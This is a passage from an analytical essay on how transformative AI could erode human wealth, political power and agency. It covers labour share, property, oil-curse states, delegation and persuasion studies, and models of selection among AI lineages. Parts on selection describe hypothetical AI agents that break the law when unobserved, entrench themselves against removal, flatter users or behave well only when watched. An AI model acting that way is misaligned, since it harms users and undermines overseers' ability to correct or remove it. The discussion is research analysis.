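The labour share would have to fall much further to match the more dramatic forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which the broader labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even then, total pay would rise if the economy grew by more than a third. In the paper's modest case, AI adds only a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment.

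Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets, so job figures could be falsely reassuring even after AI has begun to affect wages. Trammell would count the human work along the whole supply chain. A factory may have almost no workers, but people still design its machines, mine the metals and repair the power lines. When he includes all of that work, capital receives only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable. He expects some goods eventually to need no human work at any stage, but he knows of none yet.

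## Will people who do not work keep property and political power?

If human work eventually disappears from the whole supply chain, people will live on what they own and what governments pay them. Most plans for coexistence, including the dividend schemes and Hanson's scenario of comfortable retirees, depend on those incomes lasting. For that to happen, somebody more powerful would have to keep honouring the claims of people who have nothing to offer in return.

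### The case for secure property

Many people already live well without working. A widow who owns two flats may not have worked in fifteen years, yet her tenants pay her rent every month. The bank that lent against the flats and the state that taxes the rent have reasons to support her title whether or not she works.

AI agents that had lent to humans would be in the same position as the bank. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make such loans possible, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* considers letting AI agents own themselves as well.

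Respect for ownership can arise without a government. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* starts from the Hawk–Dove game, in which two equally matched parties want the same thing. Suppose it is worth 10 and losing a fight costs 30. Someone who attacks an owner has an even chance of winning if the owner fights back, and so loses 10 on average. If everybody defends their own property and leaves other people's alone, a newcomer who attacks owners does worse than the rest. Biologists call such a norm evolutionarily stable.

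The arrangement stops being stable when one party is much stronger. With these numbers, attacking is worthwhile once the attacker would win more than three fights in four. Humans would probably become weak enough for that at some stage, and their property would then depend on third parties like the widow's bank.

### How owners could lose their share without a theft

Beren Millidge, who was fairly hopeful about cooperation among AI systems, is pessimistic about whether owning capital will protect humans. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he argues that humans could enter the age of AI owning all the capital, suffer no violence and still end up with a small share of the economy.

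One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changes. Before the Industrial Revolution it was mostly farmland. Factories and railways then earned more, and their owners could expand in ways that a farmer could not. An investor who buys index funds may still fall behind, because these funds mostly track established companies, while much of the growth in a fast-changing economy comes from new ones. Successful startups often need little outside money, so their founders, some of whom may in future be AI agents, keep a large part of the gains.

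Owners also can't charge newcomers for everything they gain. A feudal landlord could set a field's rent to take nearly all the surplus because he knew roughly what the field would yield, but he would have had no idea what a cotton mill on the same land might earn. Similarly, an AI agent that rents computing time for $10 an hour and earns $14 with it has $4 left to invest, unless the owner of the computers finds out and raises the price.

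Millidge thinks that even a small leak of this kind would eventually leave the original owners with almost no share of total wealth. But the size of the leak matters a lot. Suppose humans start with all the wealth, the economy doubles ten times, and everyone reinvests everything they have. During each doubling, AI agents keep a fixed share of the new wealth that human capital produces.

| Part of the new wealth that AI agents keep | Humans' final share | Humans' final wealth, compared with the start |
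|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A 1% leak would hardly matter over any period people can plan for. Millidge guesses that established owners today capture less than half of new value, a rate that would put humans near the bottom row. But his guess describes turnover among humans, because today's newcomers are people too. AI agents could gain at that rate only if they could own things. The American state laws against AI personhood would close the most obvious route to ownership, although an agent might still hold property in a human's name. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would deliberately open that route, so the rights meant to secure peace would also reduce humans' share.

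Even in the bottom row, humans end up 58 times richer. Millidge accepts this and thinks people may live far better than they do now while their share shrinks over decades or centuries. But he expects them to lose power, and they might lose it well before they lose the wealth. Shareholders already know little about how managers run a company. They would know even less if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any human could follow.

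A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owners with well-aligned AI would not fall behind. If aristocrats had owned 80% of the capital in 1800, and 80% of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would presumably have kept their share. This argument is a form of the strategy-stealing assumption and has the same weaknesses, but it is a good answer to the claim that owners must fall behind because they don't understand the new economy.

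*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that equally good AI advisers would earn everybody the same return, so nobody's share of wealth would ever change. If that is right, humans as a group would keep their property, but a family that owned nothing when wages disappeared would have no way to acquire any.

### What happened to aristocrats and kings

Millidge and Duvenaud both use the English aristocracy as a warning. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud says that the aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but missed out on most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they became a little poorer in absolute terms.

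Several of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Some are, including the Grosvenor family, which acquired marsh and pasture west of London through a marriage in 1677. That land became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. Families with wheat fields did much worse after the 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. The difference was mostly where their land was. People choosing investments before AI changes the economy may likewise find it hard to predict which assets will keep their value.

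Today's dukes are also a misleading sample, because families that lost everything are missing from it. Other readers made this point by citing the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Settling the matter would require tracing what the descendants of a typical landed family of 1780 owned a century and a half later, and neither side in the exchange had those figures.

The loss of political power is much clearer. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and nearly all the lords survived and continued to live in considerable comfort. That supports Hanson's hope for a pleasant retirement more than it supports fears of extinction. But Russian nobles also owned land, and after 1917 many lost both their estates and their lives. Owning property did not determine which outcome a noble family got.

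Duvenaud's other case is the king who once owned everything and became a figurehead with a small income. Britain's monarchy shows how that can happen by contract. In 1760 George III gave Parliament the revenue from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed £800,000 a year. He repeatedly ran into debt and had to ask Parliament for help. Since 2012 the monarch's grant has been linked to the profits of the Crown Estate, so it can rise with the value of the land. A payment to someone with little power can evidently last for centuries, at least when the recipient is popular and there is only one royal family to support.

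Both groups lost their position to other humans, who often wanted the same things. Industrialists bought country houses and married their daughters to the sons of earls, so they had personal reasons not to abolish inherited wealth. AI agents might protect old fortunes out of commercial interest, but they would have no obvious equivalent of the industrialists' wish to join the aristocracy.

### States that do not need their citizens

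Property rights depend on courts to enforce them, so owners also depend on how a state treats people it doesn't need. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that rulers who live on oil money have less reason to answer to their citizens. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that for most of history land was scarce and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made people the scarce resource, and AI could reverse that.

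Having scarce labor to offer has never been enough on its own to protect people, and a comment on *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* gives slavery as an example. Free workers had more power than enslaved people because they could stop working or leave. Property also gives its owner more power if she can withdraw it. Someone who can move her savings abroad has some influence over a government, while someone whose only asset is a share in a national fund that she can't sell has hardly any.

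Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered several explanations. A government with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for a larger security force. Oil wealth may not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

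Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states might have been authoritarian even without oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Countries generally didn't, and some tests found the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that treating this long period as a whole obscures a change around the 1970s, when governments seized control of their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. Afterward, oil did make a transition to democracy less likely.

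The reply seems plausible, because oil money can free rulers from their citizens only if it reaches the rulers. The effect of money from AI may likewise depend on who receives it. The oil comparison is close if the money goes mainly to the state, but if a few companies keep it, the state may become weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns of both a despotic state with far better surveillance and a state that loses its legitimacy.

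Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse" in *The Intelligence Curse*. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, makes the core argument that when AI replaces labour, people become less important to production relative to things like factories and data centres, so society has less incentive to care about people. It adds that those who already hold power become more effective and harder to remove.

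Norway is the usual counterexample to the oil curse. It was an established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Perhaps oil wealth does more to prevent democracy from starting than to destroy it, which would be good for countries that are democratic when AI takes over most work. But Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, build, nurse and serve in the army. Even the harshest oil state needs soldiers who will obey. AI could remove those needs, so the oil studies may understate the danger.

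Drago and Laine want wide use of AI that makes people more productive, so that the powerful continue to need them. This could give people valuable time, but it can't be a lasting answer if AI working alone eventually becomes cheaper than a person using AI.

Sending money to people in poorer countries could create a smaller version of the same problem. The political philosopher David Wiens argues that international redistribution can weaken rulers' dependence on their own citizens. If a global fund sent a worldwide basic income through national governments, many rulers would have an income much like oil revenue. Paying people directly would be safer, because a government that wanted some of the money would at least have to tax them.

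Duvenaud expects people to campaign for bigger payments, which could also set citizens against one another, since more for one group means less for the others if the pool is fixed. A monastery and a group of surfers might have ignored each other while each earned its own living. If both depend on the state, each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less, and officials have to judge between them. Duvenaud grants that this changes if people can persuade the government to enlarge the pool.

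### Whether rivalry forces states to neglect people

Even a government that wanted to look after everyone might fear a rival that didn't. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that states that let people participate meaningfully would probably be at a competitive disadvantage.

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have developed this idea in more detail. According to Schaeffer's notes on a talk by MacInnes, a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. A technology that looks harmless can make life worse if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit people's welfare. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong.

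A worse way of life can spread without anyone preferring it, and farming may be an example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but a valley of fields could feed far more people, and farmers took over most of the good land. CSET's *National Power After AI* similarly treats AI as a change in states' environment that can turn a former handicap into an advantage. If liberal democracy spread partly because states needed their citizens, it may have been well suited to an environment that is about to disappear.

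The argument's weak point is how much competition it requires. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that a state can survive under many policies, but that remaining a great power is hard. Denmark can fall far behind China without disappearing. So rivalry might force the leading states to neglect people while smaller states remained pleasant to live in, if the leading states left them alone.

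Rivalry between states may not be the main cause of bad treatment either. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders extract as many resources as they can regardless of foreign competition, because they also have rivals at home. If so, removing foreign threats would do little for citizens. Competition can also punish states that neglect their citizens. RAND notes that nations have fallen behind because their social contract had become outdated and they could no longer adapt. This pressure helped citizens while a dynamic society needed them, but it is much less clear that it would if AI supplied the dynamism.

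### Why two states may differ from many

Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied directly to MacInnes at the same workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones get copied. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he argued that competition can settle into an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

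A simplified game, which is not Patell's own, shows one way in which the number of states could matter. Several states have equal economies. Each spends a fraction *w* of its output on people who don't work and can use the rest in a war. Attackers need *k* times the defender's strength to win. A generous state is then safe from *m* rivals that spend nothing on their people and attack together as long as

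*w* < 1 − *m*/*k*.

Military planners often use a rough rule that attackers need a three-to-one advantage, so let *k* be 3. Against one rival, a state can spend up to two thirds of its output on its people and still be safe. If there are only two states, both can be generous, because neither could conquer the other by being ruthless. Against two rivals acting together, the limit falls to one third. Against three, a state isn't safe even if it spends nothing on its people.

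More states also mean more possible allies, so generous states could defend one another, but they would have to trust each other to help. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) models how countries divide their power when they have enemies. If three or more countries are all hostile to each other, they can never all be safe in equilibrium. If one is stronger than all the others combined, only that country is safe. Otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which no country is safe. The model doesn't include citizens who need support, but governments that felt unsafe would probably cut welfare to spend more on defence.

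Some historical evidence also suggests that the number of competitors matters. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, using two centuries of data, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among them. UChicago Harris reports a model of AI companies in which each firm similarly puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the race. Faster adoption gives a government less time to find out what a technology does to its citizens, though it doesn't necessarily mean they are treated worse.

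Two states may not be safe forever either, because the simplified game leaves out growth. A state that spends a tenth of its output on its people would fall behind a ruthless rival, just as AI agents that spend on people fall behind those that reinvest everything. If the two states start equal and grow by 9% and 10% a year, the rival becomes strong enough to win after about 109 years. In a machine economy, where they might grow by 90% and 100% a year, it would take about 19 years.

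A generous state can avoid losing out to a ruthless rival if it promises people a fixed standard of living instead of a fixed share of output, because the rival's advantage then shrinks as both economies grow. Freedom might be harder to defend than income. A strike at a data centre or a year of blocked roads could cost a state more than feeding the strikers, and economic growth would not remove that cost. Governments under pressure from rivals may therefore keep paying people but stop letting them protest.

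### Evidence that would favour each side

Millidge and Duvenaud both expect a comfortable period, so rising living standards in the next few decades would be little evidence of who is right. It would be more useful to look at cases where somebody powerful has to give up a lot to keep a promise to people.

To test whether property is secure, economists could track how much of the new wealth from AI reaches pension funds, public funds and ordinary shareholders, and how much stays with founders, managers or agents that nobody effectively controls. If outside owners kept 95% or more through several doublings of the AI industry, Millidge's argument would look much weaker. It would look stronger if the fastest-growing companies stopped needing outside investors, or if shareholders won votes and managers ignored the results. If a judge ordered a profitable AI-run company to pay a group of pensioners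 and they got the money, that would be better evidence that property is secure than a hundred years of dividends paid without dispute.

For states, researchers could compare regions that automate early with similar regions that automate later. The intelligence curse predicts that governments in the first group will cut spending on schools and adult training and make it harder to strike or protest, even while revenue rises. If voters there kept their rights and won larger payments as their wages disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers would have to rule out a recession or an unrelated change of government as the cause of any difference. The oil dispute has continued because other causes are hard to rule out there too.

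MacInnes's side would gain support if governments cut protections soon after a rival did, and if the states that refused lost territory, investment or allies. It would lose support if generous states kept pace with their rivals for decades, especially in a region with many competitors. Patell's result would be easier to test if the number of leading AI powers changed. If a third or fourth country caught up with the United States and China, and those two responded by spending less on people without work, a larger number of rivals would start to look dangerous.

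## Will people keep real choice when AI agents act for them?

A woman could own shares and vote for forty years without deciding anything herself, because an AI agent picks the shares, reads the candidates' programmes and tells her how to vote. The law would still treat her as an owner and a citizen. But she would have influence only if her wishes changed what the agent did, and courts can do little to guarantee that.

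### What people gain and lose by delegating

Delegation often makes people more powerful. Someone with a good divorce lawyer gets more of what she wants than she would by arguing the case herself, although she understands less of what happens in court. AI agents could give everyone that kind of help with a lease or a tax dispute. Benjamin Boudreaux is a policy researcher who studies how AI might erode human agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says his own agency has in many ways grown, because he can now write apps and build simulations.

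How much people gain depends on how good their agent is, and they may be unable to tell. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents did all the negotiating in a marketplace at the company's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't know they were losing out. Each deal presumably looked fine on its own, so a person could fall behind for years even with a completely loyal agent.

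Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of navigating by the stars, which people can forget without harm once they have GPS. They think losing a skill matters if people needed it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. Judging an agent's work seems to be such a skill. A manager who has only ever approved shortlists may miss an odd one that someone who has hired two hundred people herself might notice.

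People may also defer to AI before they have lost any skill. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will otherwise accept whatever it suggests.

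### A model of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) tries to make this kind of loss measurable for groups. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

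Suppose a town's seven-member planning board decides by majority. Any four members can win a vote, and there are 35 such groups of four. Then some members let the same AI assistant decide how to cast their votes. Those votes are always the same, so the assistant acts as one member with several votes.

| Votes the assistant casts | Minimal coalitions | Those with only humans in them | Chance that the assistant gets its way |
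|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 35 | 15 | 66% |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 81% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last column assumes that each remaining human is equally likely to vote either way. With three votes, the assistant already wins nearly every time, but the four humans can still stop it if they all vote against it. Once a fourth member delegates, the assistant has a majority, and the three remaining humans still attend, debate and vote but can't change any result. The fourth member may have had as good a reason to delegate as the first.

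The bottom row is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An institution can measure how far it is from that state, but how close it could get and still turn back depends on factors outside the voting rule. Boudreaux mentions three: AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

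A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, all twelve jurors. So who belongs to the coalitions matters most, and that can be hard to see. If four board members had separate assistants that each voted as its owner would have, the board would decide as before, but its minutes would show the same four delegated votes. An auditor could ask members in advance how they would vote and compare their answers with the assistants' votes.

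### Control over the options

Even without a vote, AI can also decide outcomes by shaping which options reach the people who vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Boudreaux considers it the subtlest of their three pathways because people never hear about the options the AI left out. The other two are removing humans from decisions and giving AI systems their own decision-making power.

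The order of the options can be enough to sway a decision. Suppose the planning board has taken back all its votes and must choose between a park, a library and a car park.

- Two members prefer the park, then the library, then the car park.
- Two prefer the library, then the car park, then the park.
- Three prefer the car park, then the park, then the library.

When the town board votes on two options at a time, the park beats the library five to two, the library beats the car park four to three, and the car park beats the park five to two. If the board compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An assistant that drafts the agenda can therefore decide what the town builds by choosing which option comes last.

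Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum wouldn't help the board here, and neither would the laws that reserve certain decisions for people, because humans already cast all seven votes.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) compares relying on AI agents with nudging, in which planners arrange choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level affects one meal, and anyone can still choose the cake. An agent might arrange nearly every choice its owner makes, and she would be much less likely to notice the other options.

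Shortlists drawn up by AI might also disadvantage people without anyone intending it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each pair appeared in both orders, since models often favour whichever text comes first. These are the results when GPT-4 had written the model's version:

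| | Models chose GPT-4's text | Humans chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with humans matters because GPT-4 might have written better descriptions. But it is the weakest part of the study, because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, humans and models chose them about equally often.

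*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Any such advantage was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the data would very probably have revealed an advantage of five points. The models seem to share a taste for model-written text. This helps sellers, who can have any model rewrite an advert without guessing which agent the buyer uses, though they still have to pay for a good model, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Switching to another company's agent wouldn't help a buyer escape the bias.

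Models don't prefer AI text in every kind of writing. In tests of literary style in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), they picked the AI's text about half the time when it was unlabeled, around 40% of the time when it was correctly labeled, and just over 60% of the time when it was wrongly labeled as human-written. Laurito and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, so today's agents may choose differently.

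### People who hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud, looked for signs of harmful delegation in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could have these effects. Other Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

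A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe risks to values and actions were rarer. People showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of having acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates of both are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

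The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, and came back for the next line fifty or a hundred times. Others regretted sending what Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

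Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This may be because people like to defer, but it is a bad sign for competition between assistants, since a company that trains its models on approval would reward them for taking over users' decisions. Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

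These rates are low enough to be reassuring about chatbots, but less so about agents. The people in the study at least typed a question and read the answer. If an agent renews someone's insurance and declines her invitations without asking her, researchers have no conversation to rate.

### Two experiments on persuasion

An agent could also leave a decision to its owner but change her mind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, good persuasion leaves people free to choose.

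*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

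AI seems to win through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could have inspected the reasons they were given, but they could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

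Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted support by 21 points.

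The two results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of persuasive conversations, and Velez and colleagues found that such conversations rarely happen. Velez and colleagues' chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics. Those who did encounter it changed their views only slightly more, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a real argument. Users also became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot, which gives companies a reason not to try this kind of persuasion.

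A determined company could go further, since Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and no special training. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views, so moving voters on abortion or in a presidential election would probably be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has carried over to the real world.

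### From eight weeks to several decades

Small effects could still matter if they accumulate. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks. If that shift recurred every eight weeks and never faded, it would add up to 2.2 standard deviations after ten years, enough to turn a typical opponent of a policy into a strong supporter.

But opinions do move back toward where they started. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If covert persuasion faded at the same steady rate, its effect would level off at about 0.11 standard deviations, less than a third of what one open conversation achieved. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. These results suggest that today's chatbots are unlikely to slowly take over people's opinions.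 However, neither study followed anyone who had relied on an AI since childhood, or tested the fear of Kulveit and colleagues that a whole culture might come to spread through machines.

Persuasion may also become unnecessary. A company needs to change a voter's mind only while she makes the decisions herself, and an agent that already chooses what she reads, buys and signs can get the same result without persuading her. Persuasive conversations were rare in the experiment, which protected people, but that rarity would not protect them from an agent that acts on their behalf.

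Boudreaux would watch how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous, because people should override a better system less often. A hospital could learn more by occasionally slipping in a bad recommendation, under supervision, and counting how many doctors object.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office, for example, might run without its agents for one week a year as a drill. If the backlog from that week grew every year, the office would know that it was losing the ability to take back its decisions, and it would know this while the agents still followed its instructions.

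## Will selection among AI systems favour those that benefit humans?

A tax office that can still run without its AI agents can take back control of its decisions, provided the agents allow it. How the agents behave by then will depend on which lineages of AI have spread. Butler supposed that machines would be kind because they would depend on people. Anyone who expects competition to keep AI friendly needs a better reason than Butler's to think that lineages that help people will outgrow those that don't.

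### The argument that selection favours selfishness

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will favour selfish AI systems over those that benefit humans. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because lions that did so left more offspring, and they don't have to understand this to do it.

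Suppose two companies run sales agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The agents usually behave identically, but occasionally an illegal deal would be profitable and go unnoticed, and only the second company's agent takes it. That company grows, and its rivals copy its agent. Similarly, when companies switch agents off to cut costs, they tend to keep one that runs the payroll, stock control and door locks, because removing it would be disruptive. After a few rounds of cuts, most of the agents still running are hard to remove.

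Hendrycks reviews the reasons animals cooperate and concludes that most would support cooperation among AI systems but leave humans out. Animals return favours only to partners who can repay them, which is why people rarely do favours for ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups that cooperate beat groups that don't, but once humans add nothing to a mixed group, a group made up only of AI systems will beat it. Millidge's conditions for cooperative values could also produce cooperation among AI systems that leaves humans out.

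AI systems might also become kinder as they become wiser. Hendrycks replies that this requires three things: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34%.

His point about favours is hard to rebut if people have nothing left to offer. His claim that natural selection will shape AI at all is weaker, since people currently choose which systems to build and copy.

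### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems evolve but compare the process to domestication. Dog breeders select ruthlessly and get obedient animals, and a fiercely competitive market can likewise produce obedient AI if customers want obedience. Boudry and Friederich add that AI changes in large, planned jumps and that companies borrow each other's improvements, so traits have less chance than in nature to build up slowly within one line of descent.

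*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that AI will be submissive because it is selected for usefulness, but warns that its flattery could confirm people in unrealistic beliefs. This is closer to Hendrycks's position than it seems, because he also expects the spread of systems that only appear useful. Buyers select for what pleases them at the time, and Claude's users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Such selection protects people only as long as those choosing the systems can tell which ones are good and which only behave well when watched.

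It also requires a breeder, meaning that humans still decide which systems reproduce. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that evolving AI need not become selfish, and that the outcome depends on which traits are rewarded and who decides what gets copied. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be central and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. So the two sides disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of the copying.

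### How helping people could pay

Lo and Zhao study a case between those extremes. In their main model, people no longer decide which AI systems get copied but still repair them.

A lineage consists of many copies. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, every copy either spends a fraction *c* of its income on a service to people, such as public health work, or spends all of it on making more copies. Helping therefore always slows a lineage's growth in a normal cycle.

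In each cycle there is also a probability *p* that something disables the whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the weights that all the copies share, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore some of the copies. A copy has probability *s* of being restored if it helped them and 1 − *s* if it didn't, so *s* measures how accurately people target their repairs. If *s* is 1, they restore every copy that helped them and no others. If it is 0.5, helping them doesn't change a copy's chance of being restored.

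Helping works like insurance, with a small loss to the lineage in every normal cycle and a benefit after a disaster. Because growth compounds, one disaster can undo many good cycles. The following table applies the model with *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10 to 100 cycles with two failures, assuming that people target their repairs perfectly and that the lineages can't repair themselves.

| Copies that help people | Growth in a normal cycle, compared with never helping | Copies restored after a failure | Final size, compared with the most successful lineage |
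|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | 0 |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 90% | All | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses almost nothing in a failure, but helping slows its growth far more than the protection justifies. Selection favours the lineage in which a fifth of the copies help.

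### The formula and its limits

The general formula for the share of copies that help, when people offer only repairs, is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1),

where *h* is the lineage's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

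Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge. It is the value of helping as insurance, and it is higher when failures are more common and helping takes fewer resources. They call the middle term leakage, because it reflects repairs mistakenly given to copies that never helped. The last term, substitution, reflects repairs the lineage can make for itself.

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the hedge is 0.20. If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself, nothing is subtracted and the share is 0.20, as in the table. The share falls to zero if people's accuracy drops to about 0.855. If people are perfectly accurate but the lineage learns to repair itself, the share reaches zero when self-repair is about 0.20 times as good as human repair, so a lineage can lose all reason to help people while they are still much better at repairing it.

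Better engineering makes this worse, because in this model breakdowns keep AI helpful. If developers made shared failures ten times rarer, so that *p* was 0.002, repairs could sustain a share of at most 0.02.

The formula also shows what Butler's argument left out, that being useful to humanity gives a lineage no advantage unless people return the benefit to that lineage in particular. If *s* is 0.5, selection favours no helping at all, however completely AI depends on people. Suppose one lineage cures a disease, which keeps a million more people alive to repair machines. Its rivals benefit from those people too, without having worked on the cure.

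Some helping may still not be enough. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at its own rate, helpful copies add to that growth and the others reduce it. These effects become larger as AI grows relative to the human population. If they can grow without limit, humans need the helpful share to exceed

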